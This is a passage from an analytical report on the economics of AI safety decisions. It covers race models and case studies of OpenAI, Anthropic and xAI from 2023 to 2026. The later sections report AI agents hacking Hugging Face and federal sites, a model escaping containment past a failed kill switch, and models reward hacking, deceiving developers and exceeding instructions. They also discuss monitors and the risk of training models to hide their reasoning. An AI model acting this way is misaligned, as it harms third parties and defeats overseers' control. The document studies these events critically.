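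A safety feature can cost a company more when its rivals don't have to adopt it. Suppose $140 million of the $200 million cost comes from losing customers to rivals that don't have the feature. If those rivals have to adopt it too, the customers have no reason to switch, and the cost falls to $60 million.

| What executives believe | Company adopts alone ($200 million) | Rivals must adopt too ($60 million) |
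|---|---|---|
| The true estimate, 0.1 points | Adopts if w is above 0.15 | Adopts if w is above 0.01 |
| The filtered estimate, 0.01 points | Refuses even at w = 1 | Adopts if w is above 0.55 |

A company can do the right thing with hardly any concern for others if its estimate is accurate and its rivals are bound by the same rule. If the estimate has been filtered, the company needs a good deal of concern for others, even with that rule in place.

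Real decisions are more complicated than this rule. A feature may reduce several risks at once, or win customers who want a reliable product, which would lower its net cost. The rule also treats the company as one person, but the manager who decides may lose a bonus over a late launch and will probably have changed jobs before any disaster.

### Where culture affects the decision

Culture most obviously affects w, the weight a company gives to other people's losses. Few companies would state their w, but an outsider can sometimes work out a limit on it. If executives accepted the 0.1-point estimate and still refused the $200 million feature, their w was below 0.15, whatever the company's mission statement said. The law can make w matter less by making the company bear part of other people's losses.

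Culture also affects the accuracy of the estimate, and the error can be more than tenfold. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported estimates from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Over the whole shuttle programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimates.

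An estimate of a model's danger can also be too low even when nobody has deliberately lowered it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which competition pushes AI companies to keep their testing short. If a company can guess when its rivals will release their next models, that date becomes a soft deadline for its own tests. Testers then gather too little evidence to know how danger grows with capability, and their estimates can become and remain too low until a model turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone expected. An honest safety team that had only four days for its tests may therefore give the board a figure as misleading as a censored one.

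Third, culture affects who bears the burden of proof when nobody can produce a good estimate. Suppose w is 0.5, so that the feature is worth its $200 million if it cuts the risk by at least 0.036 percentage points, but the staff can say only that the true figure is between 0.01 and 0.1. Neither side can then prove its case, so with the same evidence and values, the company will go without the feature if supporters have to prove that it is worth the money and adopt it if opponents have to prove that it isn't.

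In this example, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to omit the feature. If the company adopts it and the low estimate was right, it has wasted $145 million by its own reckoning. If the company refuses and the high estimate was right, it has given up a net benefit of $350 million. With other numbers, adopting the feature could carry the larger potential loss, and a company that required proof that a precaution was unnecessary before omitting it, for every imaginable precaution, would never release anything.

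Organisations can slip into the opposite habit without choosing it. During the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Columbia, Today described a dangerous delusion at NASA that people may assume a critical system is safe unless something indicates otherwise. The article blamed the same mistake for the loss of Challenger and four Mars probes, and for the Hubble telescope's wrongly ground mirror. At an AI company, someone in a launch meeting might make this mistake by saying that the tests found no problems, without having asked whether the tests could have detected any.

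### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

The decision rule treats competition as a fixed cost, but rivals respond to one another. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how they respond. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

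The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 30 per cent. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

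Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team in this position might slightly lower its safety level, s.

- Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Beating a rival that is equally careful is worth s × e, so the gain is s × e/µ for each unit of safety given up.
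- If it was going to win anyway, it now faces a greater risk of disaster. With n equally matched teams it wins 1/n of the time, so the loss is 1/n for each unit.

A team stops cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), where µ reflects how much skill matters, e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. If the result is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. A larger µ makes the race safer because a team gains less by cutting safety when skill matters more.

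The surprising result concerns information. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind abandons most of its precautions to stay in front. For teams that already know their own capability, learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk. It raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent with full enmity and µ = 2, but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent with half the enmity and µ = 1, because a team with a comfortable lead learns that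 it can be careful and still stay ahead.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Frontier developers now know much more about their own strength, so a company is choosing between the last two columns.

Enmity is the part of the model most closely related to culture, and lowering it always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. A company whose staff believe that only they can be trusted with powerful AI has high enmity in this sense, even if their motives are good. "If we don't build it, someone worse will" is an argument for cutting corners on safety, and idealistic people may find it more persuasive than greedy ones.

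The model leaves out people who are not in the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hits every firm equally. A real company might cause terrible harm to strangers and survive, which would give it less reason to be cautious than the teams in the model.

### Later models of the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the leader is more likely to win but not certain to. It models states competing over a dangerous military technology. When rivals learn about each other's progress, some find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, while others find that they are close and drop their precautions. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead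 nearly decides the race, so in most of the cases the paper studied, public knowledge of everyone's progress is safer than private knowledge.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh changed the timing in the 2013 model, where each team chooses its safety level only once and so can't reward a rival for holding back. Real companies can watch each other and adjust. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

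*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which advances a technology until it decides to stop for good. Advancing the technology raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too. If firms learn about a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes also becomes an equilibrium.

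If each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or keep racing until disaster. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because waiting for the other to stop becomes less risky for each firm.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of getting ahead of safety is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and at levels in between the firms may race or hold back. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the secret lead it can build, and the harder restraint becomes to sustain. Secrecy is therefore dangerous in this model, which is roughly the opposite of the lesson people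 usually draw from the 2013 paper.

The later view seems more applicable to AI companies, which release models repeatedly and react to one another within weeks. But both theoretical models mainly concern two firms, and more than two companies are developing frontier AI. The kind of information that gets out also matters, because news that a rival has slowed down encourages restraint, while news of a rival's breakthrough may not.

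A safety warning can also reveal a company's progress to its rivals. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. This alerted defenders to the problem, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company in this position. When a danger is a strong enough sign of progress, a warning sometimes leads the rival to speed up, even though the rival fully believes it. The most advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

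This is a problem for a reporting culture, because the company with the most important warning has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Paying companies to report produces more warnings, but in many of the cases the model covers, it also makes each warning more likely to set off a race. Warnings sent through a confidential channel reach fewer people and provoke much less racing than public ones. If a company's only reward for speaking up is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, because otherwise it would not have given them.

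### Does competition leave culture any room?

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that good values cannot withstand competitive pressure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argued more mildly in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. He called this "the fundamental dilemma". The argument is sound but incomplete. If one company cuts its testing to launch sooner, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how they can all end up spending less on safety than any of them would like.

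Under the decision rule, with the true estimate, any company adopts the example feature if it costs less than $50 million, since self-interest is enough. No company adopts it above $1.05 billion, even at w = 1. Between those two prices, the decision depends on how much weight the company gives to other people. Competition raises the cost and so rules out some features, but it would have to raise this feature's $200 million cost more than fivefold before culture stopped mattering. A filtered estimate does more damage because it lowers the two limits to $5 million and $105 million, both below the feature's cost.

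Even if one company can afford to slow down, doing so may achieve little if its rivals carry on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which three companies each put half their computing power into making models more capable. They get through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the companies' joint interests would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow down part of the way and the risk falls to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

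A cut in risk of 18 percentage points would be very valuable, and one company out of three can hardly expect to deliver much more than a third of the benefit. Gan nevertheless presents this result as a sign of how little unilateral restraint achieves. A more serious objection is that the restrained company puts only 0.06 per cent of its computing power into capability research, which amounts to leaving the race. A milder cut, to 10 per cent, lowers the risk only from 75 to 68 per cent. The starting risk of 75 per cent is an assumption, and many researchers would put it far lower.

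Competition can also become too intense for companies to hold back. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each new firm shifts the industry's resources from safety towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects that reaching the goal would leave it worse off. Being only slightly more careful than rivals may not help much either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes things worse.

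These models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually choose. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The experimenters had expected people to behave more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

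Participants were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and they tended to do so when they were falling behind. Those who started with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later, although that link was only borderline in the fullest analysis. The experimenters had not planned these comparisons, and the participants were individuals whose risks fell only on themselves. Still, the results suggest that competition works partly through fear and imitation, which managers can influence. If a chief executive treats every rival's launch as an emergency, employees will probably cut more corners than they need to in order to compete.

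A company that is careless about safety can also lose customers. In the race game of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome. The strength of these effects depends on how often careless companies get caught.

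Competition therefore limits the influence of safety culture but doesn't eliminate it, and that culture can still lead a company to try to change the conditions of the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which count some of the losses to society find it easier to hold back together. In the worked example, a company with w = 0.05 and an accurate estimate values the feature at $100 million, so it refuses to pay $200 million alone but would gain from a rule that made everyone adopt it at $60 million each. If the company tells the public that competition prevents it from adopting the feature and then lobbies against such a rule, competition is not the real reason for its refusal.

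## What AI companies did when safety was expensive

Executives at AI companies often say they would give up money or speed for safety. Between 2023 and late 2026, several of them had to choose. OpenAI and Anthropic each took some precautions that required a large sacrifice of money or speed and backed out of others, while xAI skipped one that required fairly little of either. The companies usually gave a reason, but most of these decisions also have a less flattering explanation.

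### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to give the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years. This was expensive because OpenAI could not use the same chips to train or run products while the team was using them.

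Fortune (2024) reported the following May that OpenAI had never kept its promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to the promised 20 per cent. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's actual share was about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

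OpenAI can partly defend itself by pointing to the wording of the pledge. Spread evenly over four years, 20 per cent is 5 per cent a year, so a low figure in the first year did not by itself break the promise. But 1 to 2 per cent is less than half that rate, unless the New Yorker was measuring against a much larger total than OpenAI had in 2023.

The team kept asking for more chips, so OpenAI could not excuse its refusals by saying the team didn't need them. Scarcity is a more plausible explanation. ChatGPT was growing quickly, chips were hard to get, and each refusal may have looked sensible to the executive who made it. However, a pledge to guarantee a share of chips is only useful when chips are scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to giving a reason in an interview with the magazine, which Tech Brew quoted, when he said his "vibes" did not fit much of the traditional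 thinking about AI safety.

OpenAI published neither a schedule for the pledge nor a record of who was using its chips. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people talked to reporters.

### The release of Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a system card, the document in which developers normally report tests for dangerous capabilities and describe their safeguards. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the system card was missing.

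xAI gave no public reason. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, denied that it had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. If he was right, xAI had paid for the expensive part, the testing, and omitted the cheap part, which was telling people the results.

The simplest alternative explanation is that xAI was a young company rushing to catch up. The custom of publishing a system card at release was also weaker than xAI's critics implied. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March several weeks before publishing its model card, a similar document. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI could hardly make that argument for Grok 4, which it advertised as the most intelligent model in the world.

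xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch, and it has published cards for later models, including Grok 4.1. Its record since then is mixed. In January 2026 it restricted Grok's image tools, but only after users had made sexualised pictures of real people and regulators in several countries had stepped in.

### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

An early version of the filters that Anthropic built to stop people getting dangerous help from its models needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. For a service that costs $100 million a month to run, that would add $23.7 million a month.

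Anthropic switched on filters of this type when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but its own policy required it to act if it couldn't rule it out.

The computing power needed for this protection has since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, describes a filter that screens every exchange using little computing power and passes only the suspicious ones to a more demanding filter. This system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the single filter it was compared with, and refuses about one in 2,000 real exchanges. A company that had waited for this version would have had no such protection in the meantime. It would also have had less reason to develop it, since it would not have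 been spending computing power on an earlier filter.

Anthropic spent money on the filters even though no terrorist had used its model in an attack. Self-interest may explain part of the decision, since such an attack would have badly hurt the company. The filters also lost Anthropic few customers, because most businesses never ask a chatbot about nerve agents.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

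Earlier versions of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

In its new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to install protections while others went ahead without them. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Firstpost reported. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

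This argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops loses its influence over the others, and some of its customers and staff will go to less careful ones. But Anthropic had rivals when it first made the promise, and it must have known then that they might not stop. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic was more likely to have to keep the promise. It was already training Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it would disclose in April. Nothing public shows that the model prompted the revision, but a company that withdraws a promise just as it becomes hard to keep should expect questions about the timing.

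In the same month, Anthropic took a smaller precaution that nobody outside the company had demanded. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff saw signs that Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or scoring well in training without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in the code it wrote, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It also added too many disclaimers, to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks that had taught it these habits.

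By spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for roughly a month while staff rebuilt the system. They found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and removed those until they were fixed.

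Also in April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before going back to its old work.

Anthropic benefited from some of this commercially. A model that cheats on programming tasks annoys customers, and better security protects the company's most valuable property from thieves. The accidents with written reasoning also look worse from outside. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* took them as evidence that the company's development processes were not reliable enough for the rate of progress it expected. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written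 reasoning.)

Anthropic admits the clean-up was imperfect. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in training. The security effort mostly did not cover tests run by outside partners, and the incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July happened in one partner's test environment.

### OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, which a model can reach in two ways:

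- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Reaching the threshold triggers the rule that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Several experts thought OpenAI should have applied this rule in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode AI, who said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion, because the models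 had worked unsupervised for days and linked several unknown flaws together.

Johnson also thought OpenAI might have a defense, because the attack may not have shown that the models could exploit flaws "of all severity levels", including those that give control over the core of an operating system. That defense applies only to the first way of reaching the threshold. The second has no severity requirement, and the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone giving them that goal. OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target. Instead, its spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said a review was under way, without answering the question.

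The first such dispute that year was in February. Critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required for a model with "High" cyber ability, the level below Critical. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could.

On 7 August OpenAI read its rules more strictly. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. This was not a complete halt, but the rule requires only that OpenAI specify adequate standards before continuing, and OpenAI described its new controls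 in the same announcement.

The larger costs became public on 18 August. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards. The company wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

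OpenAI did give a figure for monitoring, estimating that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power of the monitored work. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators. These examine what the model did with its tools and whatever written reasoning is available. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra cost.

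The 20 per cent figure applies only to monitored work. If that work made up 30 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used to run its models, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total. Some commentators made the figure sound larger. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries* remarked that "nobody spends a fifth of their compute watching a problem they consider closed". The article is still right that OpenAI would not use this much computing power on monitoring if it thought the danger had passed.

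OpenAI gave safety as its reason, and the timing supports that, since it had just seen what an unmonitored model could do. The timing also fits other motives. Fifteen state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

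The delay to Astra itself was probably short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described Astra as OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability.

### Anthropic's pause

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI explained its slowdown, Constantin reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, and had also stopped some cybersecurity tests. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review.

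The two statements are hard to reconcile. The pause followed incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July and another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, so it was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. The company may have meant that it didn't need to slow its work overall. If so, the remark was defensible but unhelpful, because a rival deciding whether to hold back would have concluded that Anthropic was still training at full speed.

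During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model appears to be escaping its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic did not publish the cost. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* described the leading companies as paying lip service to a slowdown while continuing to train and release models. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic did stop some training. But neither company stopped everything, and each decided for itself when to start again.

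### The unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed further incidents. Over the summer, its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, for example, they found and used developer keys, though they collected only public information.

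OpenAI's incident report also linked the pause to a more worrying event on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, and the kill switch failed. David Robinson may have been describing the same event in his resignation essay two weeks later, when he wrote that a person had to end a run two and a half hours after the alarm. If so, the delay came about a month after OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. OpenAI was by then paying for its new monitoring, but it still could not reliably stop a model that the monitors had caught.

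On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

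This decision was expensive. OpenAI was due to hold its annual developer event the next day, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, doubted the explanation he expected from cynics, that OpenAI wanted to excite investors by making its technology sound dangerous. His reason was that investors had recently been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which counts slightly against a publicity stunt.

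OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapped" suggests, though. It plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it has kept the results of the initial training. It also made the decision days after admitting that its agents had misbehaved on government websites, when launching a more deceptive model would have been very hard to defend.

OpenAI's handling of the earlier GPT-6 Astra raises a further doubt. At launch, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than previous OpenAI models had. For instance, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked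 targets it had said were real.

OpenAI withheld one model for going beyond its instructions while another with a similar fault remained on sale. The tests of the two models may have measured different things. But withdrawing a model that customers already depended on would have cost OpenAI much more than postponing a new one.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. On September 18 Anthropic announced the first partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an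 employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its promises. A company that has until now chosen what outsiders see may find it harder to give up that control than to spend the money. Anthropic's stated reason for accepting such evaluators is that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors.

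A less generous explanation is that companies would rather choose their own inspectors than let a government choose them. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Accenture may also have a conflict of interest, since it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes embedded evaluation but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI signed up its own evaluators in November, including Apollo Research. Neither developer has yet shown that an evaluator's objection can delay a launch.

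### The record in one table

| Case | Feature and cost | Decision | Stated reason | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, superalignment, 2023–24 | 20% of its computing power at the time | Reportedly gave 1–2%, then disbanded the team | None beyond Altman's later remark | Chips were scarce and products came first |
| xAI, Grok 4, 2025 | A system card, which is cheap once the tests exist | Released without one and published it six weeks later | None | Haste, and a weak industry custom |
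| Anthropic, misuse filters, 2025 | 23.7% more computing power in an early version | Adopted, then made cheaper | It could not rule out help with weapons | Fear of a ruinous scandal |
| Anthropic, promise to pause, February 2026 | Possibly its place in the race | Withdrew the promise | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | The promise was about to become expensive |
| Anthropic, training and security, spring 2026 | Three days of training, a month's freeze and about 150 engineers | Paid | Reward hacking and growing security risks | Better products and protection of its property |
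| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | A two-week halt to some training, and about 20% more computing power for monitored work | Paid, and kept its largest run on hold | Safeguards had to keep ahead of the models | Investigations and a planned share sale |
| Anthropic, risky training, August 2026 | Several weeks' pause | Paid, but said at the time it need not slow down | It had to fix containment and monitoring | Pressure to match OpenAI |
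| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A launch planned for October | Withheld the model | Deception and exceeding instructions | A launch that week would have been indefensible |
| Anthropic, embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | At least $1 billion over five years, and loss of secrecy | Began giving access | Public accountability | A wish to choose its own inspectors |

### Does culture explain the differences?

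Incidents explain the timing better than culture does. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training within weeks of learning that their models had entered other people's systems. Before July, OpenAI already had reasoning monitors but did not run them on its hacking tests. Afterwards it accepted a 20 per cent overhead for monitoring. That overhead had not fallen, so the executives must have changed their minds about the danger or about how much trouble another incident would cause them. Under the decision rule, either change would be enough for them to accept the overhead, even if they cared no more about strangers than before.

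But an incident does not always make a company cautious. xAI went ahead with the launch of Grok 4 the day after an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X, the social network Musk also owned.

Thresholds helped when a company was willing to admit that a model might have crossed them. OpenAI used the same framework all year. In February it read the text narrowly, in July it would not say whether the text applied, and in August it decided that being unable to rule out a danger was enough reason to act. The August reading was the best of the three, but a public disaster had occurred since February. Thresholds are also weak because the company that wrote one can remove it, as Anthropic's policy revision shows.

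Competition seems to limit how much a company will give up for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of training, a month of changes and a launch, but nothing that would have put either permanently behind its competitors. Anthropic's promise to pause was the only item in the table that might have done that, and Anthropic withdrew it. Nolan suggests that the two companies have also begun competing to appear more attentive to safety. This may be vanity, but it is useful if customers and investors can tell real precautions from announcements.

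It is difficult to tell how much companies were responding to the incidents and how much to fear of regulation, because the same events alarmed both executives and officials. Companies probably weren't afraid of a new federal law, since President Trump said in the week of OpenAI's second pause that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". The attorneys general were a more immediate threat, because a company that carried on as before could expect them to use that against it.

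Culture is the most useful explanation for decisions that nothing forced a company to make. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training because of odd notes in a model's code, before any public scandal. OpenAI has made similar decisions, such as strengthening its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, without waiting for an accident. The missing Grok 4 system card also points to culture, or at least to the priorities of xAI's leaders. Publishing one would have taken fewer resources than any other precaution in the table, so competition is a poor excuse for omitting it.

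The evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic differ greatly is weaker than their reputations suggest. The two companies behaved similarly after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's best evidence of early caution comes from its own account, published in August while it was explaining its failures. OpenAI may have made similar voluntary sacrifices and never described them.

The public record also makes both companies look better than a complete one would, because they announce the precautions they adopt but seldom disclose those they considered and rejected. The superalignment shortfall became public only because former insiders objected to it, and an employee whose safety proposal was rejected in a budget meeting may never tell anyone. Outsiders also don't hear about the reckless ideas that sensible managers turned down.

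Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, asked for predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI resumes training when it is confident in its own safeguards, and Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to stop. Both approaches depend on the judgement of people who had very recent reasons to be careful in the autumn of 2026. Their culture will face a harder test after a year or two without an incident, when budget planners notice how much computing power the monitors use.

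## How regulation and safety culture affect each other

A law still applies when people have forgotten the last incident and monitoring seems too expensive. Legislators can require parts of a safety culture, protect people who speak up, or stop caution from putting a company at a competitive disadvantage. They can also reduce safety to paperwork, usually unintentionally. Recent laws in the European Union, California and New York show how far requirements and protections can go. The best evidence on competition and paperwork comes from nuclear power and aviation.

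### Requiring the parts of a safety culture

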